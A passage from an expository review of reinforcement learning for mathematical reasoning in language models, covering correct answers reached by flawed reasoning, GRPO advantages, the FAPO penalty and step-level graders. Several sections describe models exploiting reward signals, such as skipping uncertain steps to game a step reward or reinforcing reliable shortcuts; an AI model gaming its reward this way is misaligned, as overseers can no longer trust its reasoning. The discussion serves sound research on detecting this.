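| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

The choice of questions inflates these rates. Mang and colleagues picked questions that their small Qwen model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with flawed reasoning. Every question was therefore already known to allow a correct answer from flawed reasoning. The annotators also noted that o4-mini tended to skip steps, so some of its flaws may be steps it left out of the write-up.

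Many of the errors were gaps in a proof. In one question, Gemini and Claude calculated a few values of a sequence that seemed to repeat, then treated the repetition as established. In another, about two rectangles with four corners on the same line, none of the models' solutions accounted for the different orders the corners could come in. The experiment is good evidence that the leading models of 2025 still gave correct answers with flawed reasoning, but it does not measure how often they did so on ordinary problems.

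When a problem asks for a proof, graders mark the argument itself. *MathArena* (2025) tested over 50 models on recent competitions and found that the best of them outperformed the top 1% of human participants. However, models scored below 40% on the proofs for the 2025 IMO.

By the summer of 2026, the strongest models could write complete olympiad proofs. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports how five models did on the six problems of the 2026 IMO, which appeared after all the models' training data. A proof earned 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if any necessary step was unproved. A model other than the proof's author audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 proved all six problems, both in its developer's coding agent and in AutoFyn, the report's own agent software. The weaker models did not prove Problem 3 in any of their eighteen runs.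 The choice of agent software made a large difference to some of them, such as the open model GLM 5.2, which scored 20.7 of 42 points in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes another system, built on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. Official IMO graders gave its proofs 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Four proofs earned full marks, so the other two earned only 2 points between them, although the system's own panel of verifiers had cleared all six for submission.

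Research problems were harder. In June 2026 the First Proof benchmark tested AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own work whose proofs nobody had published. The best system scored 6 out of 10 (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). According to Scientific American, the expert graders passed proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, as a journal might, and a few borderline answers left the final scores slightly uncertain.

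On olympiad problems, the gap between correct answers and sound reasoning has narrowed considerably. In 2025 Guo and colleagues found no sound reasoning behind 13 correct IMO answers, and a year later the best model could prove every problem in the contest. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2026 systems had to produce proofs and some of them searched through many attempts first. The Nemotron system generated about 707 million tokens to find its six submissions. Graders also read only the finished proof, not the reasoning trace before it. A model that can write a full proof when the task requires one may still guess from a pattern when only the final number is graded, and proof scores do not measure how often it does.

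### How far to trust the graders

Nearly all these figures depend on a person or model deciding what counts as a flaw. Human experts often disagree, as the previous section explained, and they cannot assess some solutions. The annotators for Mang and colleagues dropped four problems that they could not follow or were unsure about. Model graders are cheaper and can read far more solutions, but they make systematic errors.

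Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with their annotators on 859 solutions with correct answers. About half came from the model trained on outcome rewards and the rest from a version trained on rubrics.

| | Gemini passed it | Gemini flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators passed it | 462 | 93 |
| Annotators found a flaw | 9 | 295 |

Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that the annotators had judged flawed. It also flagged 93 of the 555 they had passed (17%), which does not fit the paper's description of "very few spurious accusations". The trace error rate was 35% according to the annotators and 45% according to Gemini.

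False alarms matter most where real flaws are rare. On the MATH problems, the easiest large group, the annotators found flaws in only 44 of 316 solutions. Gemini flagged all 44, plus 50 that the annotators had passed, so more than half of its flags were wrong by the annotators' standard. On OlympiadBench, where flaws were common, the annotators agreed with 118 of its 136 flags. A study that uses a model judge to show that easy problems also have many flawed positives should therefore include a human check.

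Some of the 93 disputed solutions may contain real errors that the annotators missed. But Gemini was probably too strict about many of them, since it had instructions to report "imprecise points" as well as errors. The judge models that Ding and colleagues tested also tended to be too strict.

Graders can be too harsh on a sound solution with an untidy line, but they can also be too generous to a wrong proof with the right outline. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs* (2026) describes a wrong proof to which a human grader gave 2 points. A model grader with a mark scheme gave it 7 on average over 16 attempts, awarding every item in full. The mark scheme listed the parts of a correct proof, such as defining a graph and applying a particular theorem, and the wrong proof had parts that looked like them. Smaller graders did better without a mark scheme because they had to examine the argument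 more closely. The strongest graders did not have this problem and used the mark scheme as extra information.

Giving a model the correct answer doesn't help it much in finding flawed steps. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as step checkers, including o4-mini and the small GPT-5.4-nano. The models found the first wrong step in 58% to 67% of cases, whether or not the prompt included the correct answer. Some of the errors in that test were only redundant steps. On the items about unsound reasoning, the models found the first wrong step in 71% to 77% of cases. Providing the answer made no statistically significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

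A single score can also make a judge look better than it is. Guo and colleagues scored judges by F1, which combines the share of solutions they flag that are actually flawed with the share of flawed solutions they catch. OpenAI's o1 scored 94% on the IMO problems but 20% on those from OpenMathReasoning. None of the 31 IMO solutions to answer-finding problems had sound reasoning, so a judge could do well there by rejecting nearly everything.

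More specific instructions helped more reliably. When Guo and colleagues gave QwQ-32B a list of error types to look for, its overall F1 score rose from 53% to 67%. The score reached 74% when the model also checked each step separately. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the list alone raised the score from 76% to 83%, and checking each step separately added less than one point.

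## What happens to reasoning when only the answer is rewarded

Ding and colleagues print a solution that shows what an outcome reward can let through. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, wrote it for a problem from the 2024 AIME. Alice chooses a set of positive integers. Bob lists every set of positive integers whose largest element is one of Alice's numbers, and his list has 2,024 sets. The task is to find the sum of Alice's numbers.

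The model miscounts the sets that each number contributes, then guesses that Alice chose every number from 1 up to some limit. A limit of 10 gives about half the sets it needs, and a limit of 11 gives too many. The model settles on 10 anyway and adds the numbers from 1 to 10 to get 55. Alice's numbers are really 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which also add up to 55.

An outcome reward makes every line of this solution more probable. How this affects the model's reasoning over a full training run depends on how the other attempts at the same problem turn out.

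### Scoring a group of solutions

The method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero is called group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and most of the experiments below use some version of it. As in the R1-Zero example, a solution's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the solution carries the same advantage. GRPO also limits the size of each update. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, training tries to raise

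$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

The clip function holds $\rho$ between the two limits, which keeps one round of training from changing the model too much. Ding and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. In a solution with a positive advantage, raising a token's probability by more than 28% in one round therefore brings no further gain.

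Take a group of eight solutions, of which three are sound, two are flawed positives and three have wrong answers. Ding and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.97, so the five correct solutions each have an advantage of about +0.77 and the three wrong ones about −1.29. The two flawed solutions get exactly as much encouragement as the three sound ones. (Rewards of 1 and 0 would produce the same advantages, because the formula removes differences of scale.)

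If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0, so the group provides no training signal. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) follows a common practice and drops such groups from training. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for this kind of training on outcome rewards.) So once a model always gets a question right, the outcome reward gives it no further incentive to improve its reasoning about that question, even if most of the reasoning is flawed.

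### Flawed positives during training

In October 2025, Ding and colleagues tested three open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-1.7B, for flawed positives on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Using Qwen3-32B to judge the reasoning, they found that between 20% and 40% of the correct solutions were flawed. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with outcome rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed at about 30%.

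This result is unsurprising because sound and flawed solutions that reach the correct answer receive equal advantages. If training raises the probability of both by the same factor, their ratio stays the same. In the group of eight, if training eliminated every solution with a wrong answer, the model would always answer correctly, but 40% of its solutions would still be flawed.

The share of flawed solutions can also stay flat despite some improvement, because the model solves harder problems as it trains. Suppose it starts with 100 correct solutions to easy problems, 30 of them flawed. Later only 20 of those 100 are flawed, but it has added 50 correct solutions to hard problems, 25 of them flawed. The overall share is still 30%, or 45 out of 150, although its reasoning on the easy problems has improved. Ding and colleagues don't separate these possibilities. Their result does show that outcome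 training did not clear away flawed positives as accuracy improved.

Ding and colleagues argue that flawed positives help early in training and do harm later. Early on, when the model is weak, it produces few sound solutions to learn from, and a flawed solution may still contain useful steps. In a trial run, they used Qwen3-32B to find the flawed positives and gave them the same reward as wrong answers. The model being trained improved more slowly at first than with ordinary outcome rewards but finished with a clearly higher score on the 2024 AIME.

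They also found that flawed positives were most common on problems the model seldom solved, and took this to show what happens early in learning. This evidence is weaker because it compares different problems at a single point in time, and the share of flawed positives tends to be higher on hard problems anyway, as the previous section explained.

### A penalty that changes sign

As a remedy, Ding and colleagues propose Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), which subtracts 1 from the reward of each flawed positive. A sound solution then earns 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. In the group of eight, the mean reward is now 0 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so the sound solutions have an advantage of about +1.15, the flawed ones 0 and the wrong ones about −1.15.

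The flawed solutions come out at exactly 0 only because this group has as many sound solutions as wrong ones. If $s$ is the share of sound solutions, $w$ the share of wrong ones and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, the advantage of a flawed positive is

$$A_{\text{flawed}}=\frac{w-s}{\sigma}$$

It is positive when wrong solutions outnumber sound ones and negative in the opposite case. The table shows what happens to the same two flawed solutions in three groups.

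| Sound, flawed, wrong | Correct (no penalty) | Wrong (no penalty) | Sound (penalty) | Flawed (penalty) | Wrong (penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3, 2, 3 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 5, 2, 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

While the model mostly fails at a problem, it can learn from solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Once it can solve the problem properly, training makes those flawed solutions less likely, and nobody has to decide in advance when to switch. The penalty on flawed solutions also works when every answer is right. If three solutions are sound and five are flawed, for example, rewarding only the answer provides no training signal, but adding the penalty gives the sound solutions an advantage of +1.29 and the flawed ones −0.77.

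A larger penalty makes the switch happen sooner. With a penalty of $\lambda$, the flawed solutions get a negative advantage once $s/w$ exceeds $2/\lambda-1$. Ding and colleagues tried three settings on the 7B model, which scored 32.1 without a penalty. It scored 34.6 when the switch came at two sound solutions for each wrong one, 36.8 at one for one, and 39.6 at one for two. The harshest setting did best, so the default of 1 may be too lenient for this model. (The paper lists the penalties for the first and last settings as 1/3 and −1/3, but its own formula gives 2/3 and 4/3. The printed figures match the reward left to a flawed positive, $1-\lambda$, and are probably a slip.)

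FAPO needs a flaw detector, and Qwen3-32B is too slow to run throughout training. Ding and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-32B mark the first error in about 85,000 solutions with correct answers, and trained a 4B model on the marks. The 4B model earned a reward for the right verdict and lost part of it for placing the error too far from the marked step, so it could not do well by guessing yes or no. On correct solutions from ProcessBench, its F1 score was 89.4%, compared with 81.2% before training and 87.8% for Qwen3-32B. Running the detector added less than 20% to the training time.

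The main test used Qwen2.5-32B. The table compares ordinary outcome training with FAPO; Qwen3-32B judged the flawed shares, which are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, outcome reward | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

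Accuracy also rose on two other sets of mathematics problems and on a programming test, where it went from 28.6% to 33.6%. Accuracy doesn't depend on any judge of reasoning, so the penalty evidently did more than teach the model to write in a style that the detector wouldn't flag.

The fall in the flawed share is harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B produced the labels used to train the detector and also measured the result, so a model that had learned to make errors the detector missed would probably score well too. The researchers also read 20 solutions with correct answers from each model on each test, and found flaws in 15 of the ordinary model's 60 and 9 of the FAPO model's 60. This also suggests a fall, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

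On the multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of the correct answers still came from flawed reasoning. The detector was trained on mathematics, and a model can often pick the right option out of four without a sound argument.

Ding and colleagues also tried a finer reward, based on the share of steps that were correct before the first error, but the model could exploit it more easily than the plain penalty. The model's accuracy rose quickly and then stalled. It had learned to skip the steps it was uncertain about, which left gaps in the reasoning.

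### The case for outcome rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning even without any penalty. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so it earns more reward on average.

Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound traces, $a$ the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and $b$ the chance that an unsound one does. Wen and colleagues assume that $a>b$, which they call logical coherence. For a large group, the average advantages are then

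$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad\text{unsound: }\frac{-p\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes sound traces steadily more common.

The group of eight fits this pattern. If all three wrong solutions have unsound traces, then $p=3/8$, $a=1$ and $b=2/5$. The average advantage is +0.77 for the sound traces and −0.46 for the unsound ones. The unsound average is negative because three of the five unsound traces reach wrong answers and get −1.29 each, while the two that reach the right answer still get +0.77 each. Ding and colleagues' claim about flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer and Wen and colleagues' claim about flawed reasoning in general are both true of this group.

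How training treats a flawed solution that reached the right answer depends on why it succeeded. Training will discourage a bad method that succeeded only by luck, since errors that cancel once seldom cancel again. A shortcut that works reliably has a positive advantage nearly every time, so training reinforces it even if unsound reasoning as a whole has a low average advantage. Training may even raise $b$, the rate at which unsound reasoning reaches the right answer, because it weeds out the unsound methods that fail and keeps the ones that work. Wen and colleagues expect $b$ to fall as training goes on, but their proof doesn't establish this. If $b$ instead rises towards $a$, the rate for sound reasoning, the average advantages of both kinds of reasoning shrink towards 0, and training favours sound reasoning less and less.

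The argument would also apply to any other property that correlates with right answers. Wen and colleagues apply it to length, arguing that outcome rewards make traces longer because long traces reach the right answer more often than short ones. They say this may be why models overthink simple problems. Outcome rewards would also reinforce a shortcut that reliably leads to right answers.

### When the assumption fails

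A trace that is accurate and complete should end in the right answer, so $a$ is normally close to 1. The assumption that $a>b$ can then fail if the checker rejects sound solutions, for example because the reference answer is wrong, or if nearly all the unsound traces succeed too. If a model misread the pens problem in the same way every time, and its two errors always cancelled, $b$ would be 1 for that problem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have picked up mistaken habits in its original training that happen to give right answers. Outcome rewards could then reinforce those habits. Wen and colleagues suggest human feedback or learning from another source's solutions as remedies.

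Sound reasoning can lose to a shortcut even when the assumption holds. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) gives a small example. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model has to write two more digits, each 1 or 2. The checker accepts 1, 1 after either prompt, accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt was 1, and never accepts a mixture. The correct method is therefore to write 1 both times, while writing 2 both times works in half of cases.

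Suppose the model writes 1 with probability $p_0$ at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds only by writing another 1, so its chance of success is $p_0$. If its first digit is 2, it needs another 2 and the right prompt, so its chance is $(1-p_0)/2$. The two chances are equal when $p_0=1/3$. When $p_0=0.2$, the model succeeds 20% of the time after starting with 1, the correct digit, and 40% of the time after starting with 2. Training therefore moves the model towards 2, which makes a correct start even less likely to succeed in the next round.

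Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, a model that starts below one third ends up writing 2, 2 every time and is right half the time. A model that starts above one third learns the correct method.

The correct sequence always succeeds here, and the other sequences taken together succeed at most half the time, so $a$ is greater than $b$ throughout. Yet training drives the probability of the correct sequence toward zero. This can happen because a language model generates its steps one at a time. If it usually gets the rest of a solution wrong after a correct first step, training can make that step less likely. Wen and colleagues instead treat sound traces as a class whose probability rises when their average advantage is positive.

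In Barzilai and colleagues' heavily simplified setup, training uses only accepted solutions, and the model in their example chooses between two fixed digits. They think that in real reasoning problems a correct step usually makes success more likely. They prove that when this holds, outcome rewards lead to the correct steps, and the number of training rounds grows only with the square of the number of steps. The risk that outcome rewards fail to do this is greatest when the model is weak for the problem, because it then seldom completes a solution it started correctly.

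### Measuring sound answers

Wen and colleagues also tested their view. Earlier work had found that an untrained model could match or overtake its trained version if both had many attempts at each problem and one right answer was enough. This suggested that training only made the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's late successes were right answers reached through flawed reasoning, so they counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct.

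They call the measure CoT-Pass@$K$, where CoT stands for chain of thought. If $D$ of $G$ solutions pass on both counts, the chance that a random choice of $K$ includes at least one of them is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

The usual measure, Pass@$K$, replaces $D$ with the number of correct answers. In the group of eight, two solutions picked at random have an 89% chance (1 − 3/28) of including at least one with a correct answer, and a 64% chance (1 − 10/28) of including at least one that is also sound.

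The experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that another team had trained on the DAPO-Math problems. An 8B model from DeepSeek checked the reasoning in each trace three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the original model caught up in correct answers as the number of attempts grew, but it stayed well behind in answers backed by sound reasoning, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the original model's training data was collected.

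On a single attempt, a model could get a higher CoT-Pass score because it answered more problems correctly, even if the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed the same. The gap at 1,024 attempts is much harder to explain by accuracy, because both models had found correct answers to similar numbers of problems.

The advantage was much less clear on two easier sets of problems, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the untrained model could already find sound solutions in a few attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics questions, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attributed this to the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

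They also repeated the training and tracked the reasoning traces throughout. The share of correct answers backed by sound reasoning rose from the first few rounds on both easy and hard questions, but it rose slowly, and on the hard questions it rose more slowly than accuracy. After 180 rounds, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial part of its reasoning was still flawed. Rewarding only the answer provides almost no further training signal on those questions.

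This result is more hopeful than the flat 30% that Ding and colleagues found with the same kind of training problems. The two studies used different models and judges. Wen and colleagues also calculated the sound share for each question before averaging, so newly solved hard problems could distort their figure less. Even so, their results show that outcome rewards improve reasoning too slowly to remove most flawed positives by the time accuracy levels off.

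### Problems where reasoning does not improve

The improvement may be limited to certain problems. Chen, He and Zhao looked at questions that small models solved in fewer than 10% of attempts before training. They called a question unlearnable if the model found the right answer at least once during training but still solved it in fewer than 10% of attempts afterward. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the hard questions were unlearnable and 26% improved steadily. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 22% and 32%.

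The gap between the two kinds of question remained even when the researchers made each group contain exactly one correct solution and seven wrong ones, so a shortage of correct solutions could not explain it.

They then had GPT-5-mini rate the reasoning behind Qwen2.5-0.5B's correct answers from 0 to 5. On the questions the model learned, the reasoning improved considerably early in training. On the unlearnable ones, it began worse and mostly stayed bad. One of those questions asks for the volume of the region where $|x+y+z|+|x+y-z|\le 8$ and none of the coordinates is negative. The model describes the region as a flat square with two corners that have negative coordinates. It gives the square's area as 256, although a square with those corners has an area of 128, then multiplies by an unexplained 1/8 to get 32, which is the correct volume.

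An outcome reward counts this as a success, but the method doesn't work on any other problem. Chen, He and Zhao found a sign of this in the network updates from correct solutions. The updates for easy questions were similar to one another, while those for each unlearnable question resembled almost nothing else in the training data. The researchers think that the model represents these problems badly from the start and that reinforcement learning can't easily fix this. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that outcome training changes what a model writes but not its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors.

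In some small experiments, reasoning got worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K and rated its traces on 45 test questions, whether or not the answers were right. They rated 56% of the traces as valid before training and 40% after training on outcome rewards, a difference of seven traces. For a version rewarded only for matching the numbers in reference solutions step by step, the figure was 22%, although the paper's abstract reports that this version produced more valid steps. Outcome rewards also worsened the reasoning in a chess experiment. Across 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues found no general rise in causal importance or sufficiency.

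The largest model trained in any of these studies has 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the problems are mathematical. GRPO calculates advantages the same way for a model of any size, so a stronger model trained only on answers would get the same credit for a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning. It might reach such answers less often, though, because stronger models find sound solutions more often and their sound starts are more likely to lead to correct answers. The models of late 2026 therefore meet the conditions for the argument of Wen and colleagues better than a 0.5B model does, with the most likely exceptions being the problems they find hardest.

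### Learning step scores from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, proves that under certain conditions, learning from the total reward for each attempt doesn't take much more data than learning from a reward for each step. This appears to make step-by-step rewards less necessary.

The proof reconstructs the step rewards from the totals. Suppose a task has two steps, with a choice between X and W at the first and between Y and Z at the second. The attempt X, Y earns a total of 3, while X, Z and W, Y earn 2 each. Replacing Y with Z lowers the total by 1, and so does replacing X with W. A learner can therefore predict that W, Z will earn 1 without trying it. With real data, the method fits a reward function whose step scores add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. It then uses that function to fill in step rewards for a second batch of attempts,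 and runs any algorithm that requires them.

If $n$ is the number of attempts in the data and $H$ the number of steps in each, the error in the estimated total reward of a new way of acting is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures coverage, and it is at least 10 if the new way of acting takes some step ten times as often as the attempts in the data did. For a given accuracy, the data needed grows with the cube of the number of steps. This can be a lot of data, but the growth is far slower than the exponential growth one might expect when only totals are available.

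The theorem does not imply that a model rewarded for right answers will reason soundly. It defines the total reward as the sum of the true step rewards, so for the two pens solutions in the first section, a learner would receive totals of 3 and 1, which reflect the bad steps in the flawed solution. A checker of final answers gives both solutions 1. The theorem concerns the detail lost in adding up step scores, but a reward for right answers never contained those scores. If the true reward depends only on the answer, the theorem guarantees a model that gets answers right, and a model can do that with a reliable shortcut.

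The reconstructed scores don't necessarily identify good steps either. In the example with X and Y, the totals fit equally well if X is worth 2 and Y is worth 1, or the reverse. The theorem is unaffected because the same attempt has the highest total either way, but the ambiguity matters to anyone trying to find the faulty step.

The coverage condition is also hard for language models to meet. The proof's advantage comes from situations that many different attempts pass through. A language model that writes one token at a time never reaches the same situation from two different beginnings, because its situation includes all the text so far. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges that in this setting the coverage of single steps essentially reduces to the coverage of whole attempts, and $C$ can then grow exponentially with length.

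The theorem also assumes a fixed set of past attempts, whereas in GRPO the model generates new ones as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, proves that learning from total rewards can still be efficient in that setting if coverage is good enough. It also gives a two-step problem in which the data needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward if the learner receives only totals, but roughly with the square of that complexity if it receives a reward for each step.

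## Step-by-step rewards from human labels and learned graders

Those theorems assume that the true score of each step is known. In practice, the scores come from people or learned graders. Both can make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them during training.

### The first full comparison

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K's school math problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. One version imitated the human-written solutions. Another began with five worked examples in its prompt and then learned only from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each model wrote 96 solutions to every test question and gave the most common answer. The imitating model got 22.3% of the questions wrong and the outcome-trained model 23.5%. But among solutions that reached the right answer, human raters found mistakes in the reasoning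 of 11.4% of the imitating model's and 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's.

The researchers also trained two graders. The first, a process reward model, learned to predict after each step whether everything so far was correct. To train it, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that the language model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The second grader also made a prediction after each step, but its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. The researchers could use either grader to pick the best of the 96 solutions or to supply the reward for further training.

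| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Trace error rate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | Outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
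| Rewards from outcome-trained grader | Outcome-trained grader | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then rewards from outcome-trained grader | Outcome-trained grader | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then rewards from step-trained grader | Step-trained grader | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The lowest trace error rate was 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system, a much larger model that relied on prompting alone. But the grader used to reach 3.4% was trained without step labels. A model trained against an outcome-trained grader reached a trace error rate of 5.5% even without imitating human solutions.

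The outcome-trained grader learned to judge individual steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on for only 77%. The way outcome labels are assigned explains part of this gap. If a solution first goes wrong at the third step, its outcome label marks the first step as bad too, but a grader that has read only the first step can't detect the later error. However, Uesato and colleagues found much the same pattern when they counted only the last step. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They also warn that the pattern may hold only where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. That is true of school mathematics but not of olympiad problems, where an outcome-trained grader would learn from many flawed solutions labelled as correct.

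The ranges in the table are wide because the raters disagreed. The low end is the share of traces in which both raters found a mistake, and the high end is the share in which at least one did. For the system with the 3.4% rate, the low end is zero because no trace was marked as flawed by both raters. With 200 traces per system, the differences between the last few rows are too small to be meaningful. The drop from about 11% to about 4% when a grader replaces the majority vote is more believable, though those ranges also overlap.

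Training against the step-trained grader did no visible harm here but did not improve the traces either. The rate was 3.5% when the grader was used only to choose among solutions and 3.8% when it also supplied the reward. The training was mild. In each round, the model wrote 96 candidates for every step, kept the one with the highest score, and then learned to imitate the results. The researchers ran five rounds and kept the model with the fewest wrong answers, so final answers also influenced where training stopped.

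### Choosing among finished solutions

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unpromising. The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with their current grader, because the grader had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

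The finished grader, built on GPT-4 and trained on step labels, picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. Its lead over a grader trained on final answers grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent American school exams and competitions, with 100 solutions to each, the step-trained grader picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two graders had learned from different solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models, identical solutions, and labels from their large grader, and training on step labels again gave better results. OpenAI called this result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better.

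All these scores count final answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the chosen reasoning was sound. They also come from selecting among finished solutions, which exploits a grader's mistakes much less than training does. Suppose a model produces some meaningless text once in 100,000 attempts, and the grader gives that text its top score. A set of 1,860 solutions to one problem, the most that Lightman and colleagues generated, would have less than a 2% chance of containing the text, and the error would affect only that problem. A training run of 500 rounds with 512 solutions each would probably produce it two or three times. Each time, the update would make the text more likely, and 17 doublings would raise its probability from one in 100,000 to nearly 1.

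Graders that are about equally good at choosing solutions can produce very different results when used as rewards in training. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) had ten graders choose the best of eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Their accuracies, averaged over three benchmarks, all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%. A grader trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues scored 60.0%, and one trained without any labels scored 60.1%. The researchers then used these two graders as the reward in reinforcement learning on a closely related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model trained successfully with the label-free grader but collapsed within 50 rounds with the one trained on human labels.

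### Step labels without annotators

Because human step labels are expensive, many graders learn from estimated ones. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a common recipe. A model takes the solution up to some step and finishes it several times over, and the label depends on how often it gets the right answer:

$$c_t=\frac{\text{continuations from step }t\text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{all continuations from step }t}$$

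A "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, while a "hard" label is 1 if any succeeds and 0 if none does. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) saves computation by using binary search to find the mistake. It tests the middle of the solution first. If any continuation from there succeeds, it searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this process on the chosen half, so a 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16.

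The flawed pens solution, in which two mistakes cancel, shows what goes wrong. Suppose the model writes eight continuations from each step.

| Solution so far | Continuations that reach 16 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 boxes make 26 pens. | 2 (the model recalculates) | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 pupils take 10 pens. | 7 (the model subtracts 10 from 26) | 0.88 | 1 |
| 26 − 10 = 16 pens remain. | 8 | 1 | 1 |

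The hard labels mark every step as correct. The soft labels are worse in one respect, because they rise sharply at the second mistake, which makes the right answer easier to reach. Both kinds of label still depend on the final answer, so a grader trained on many such cases would learn to reward errors that cancel, which step-by-step grading was meant to catch.

The labels also depend on which model finishes the solution. *Athena* (2025) points out that a strong model can recover from a wrong step, while a weak one can fail even after a correct step. As continuation models improve, hard labels will therefore tend to mark more wrong steps as correct.

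On ProcessBench, the benchmark of expert-annotated solutions, a grader's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy at finding the first wrong step in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting solutions with no errors. *SCOPE* (2025) reports an average score of 31.5 for the *Math-Shepherd* grader and 56.5 for a Qwen grader trained on human labels from Lightman and colleagues. On the hardest problems, the *Math-Shepherd* grader located the first error in 14% of flawed solutions, compared with 30% for the Qwen grader. The two graders started from different base models, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. *SCOPE*'s own grader, which also learned from automatic labels, scored 54.4, so such labels need not be much worse than human ones.

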